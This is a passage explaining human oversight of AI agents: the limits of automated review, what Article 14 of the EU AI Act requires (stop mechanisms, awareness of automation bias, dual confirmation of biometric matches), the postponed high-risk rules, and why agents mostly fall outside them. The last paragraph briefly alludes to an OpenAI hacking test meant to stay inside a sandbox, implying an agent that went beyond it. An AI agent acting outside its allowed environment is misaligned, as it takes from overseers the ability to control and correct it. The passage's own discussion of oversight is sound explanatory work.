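Automated review has a mixed record in robotics. Only onboard software can respond fast enough to shut down an overheating engine near Saturn, and engineers can test it against known faults. But the program that Chiou and colleagues built to monitor robot operators often misclassified detours as bad driving. A software agent's purpose can be just as hard to infer. Automated review is therefore most useful for starting a pause, which people can reverse if it was a mistake. Using it to approve irreversible steps is riskier, because a mistake does harm before anyone can correct it.

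### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

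The article does not specify how quickly people must be able to intervene, but it requires oversight that suits the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A provider whose agent takes 150 actions before anyone can press the button might therefore struggle to show that the oversight is effective, unless the agent pauses by itself. The article also requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Anyone who approves requests all day is at risk of it.

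The article requires approval before action in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police, migration and border work. The second confirmation doubles the reviewers' workload, but a wrong arrest is hard to undo.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

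Even then, Article 14 would probably not cover agents like those in the two 2026 cases. Most software agents are not in a high-risk category, and the Act generally excludes research and testing done before a system goes on the market or into use. That exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had intended its hacking test to stay inside a sandbox.
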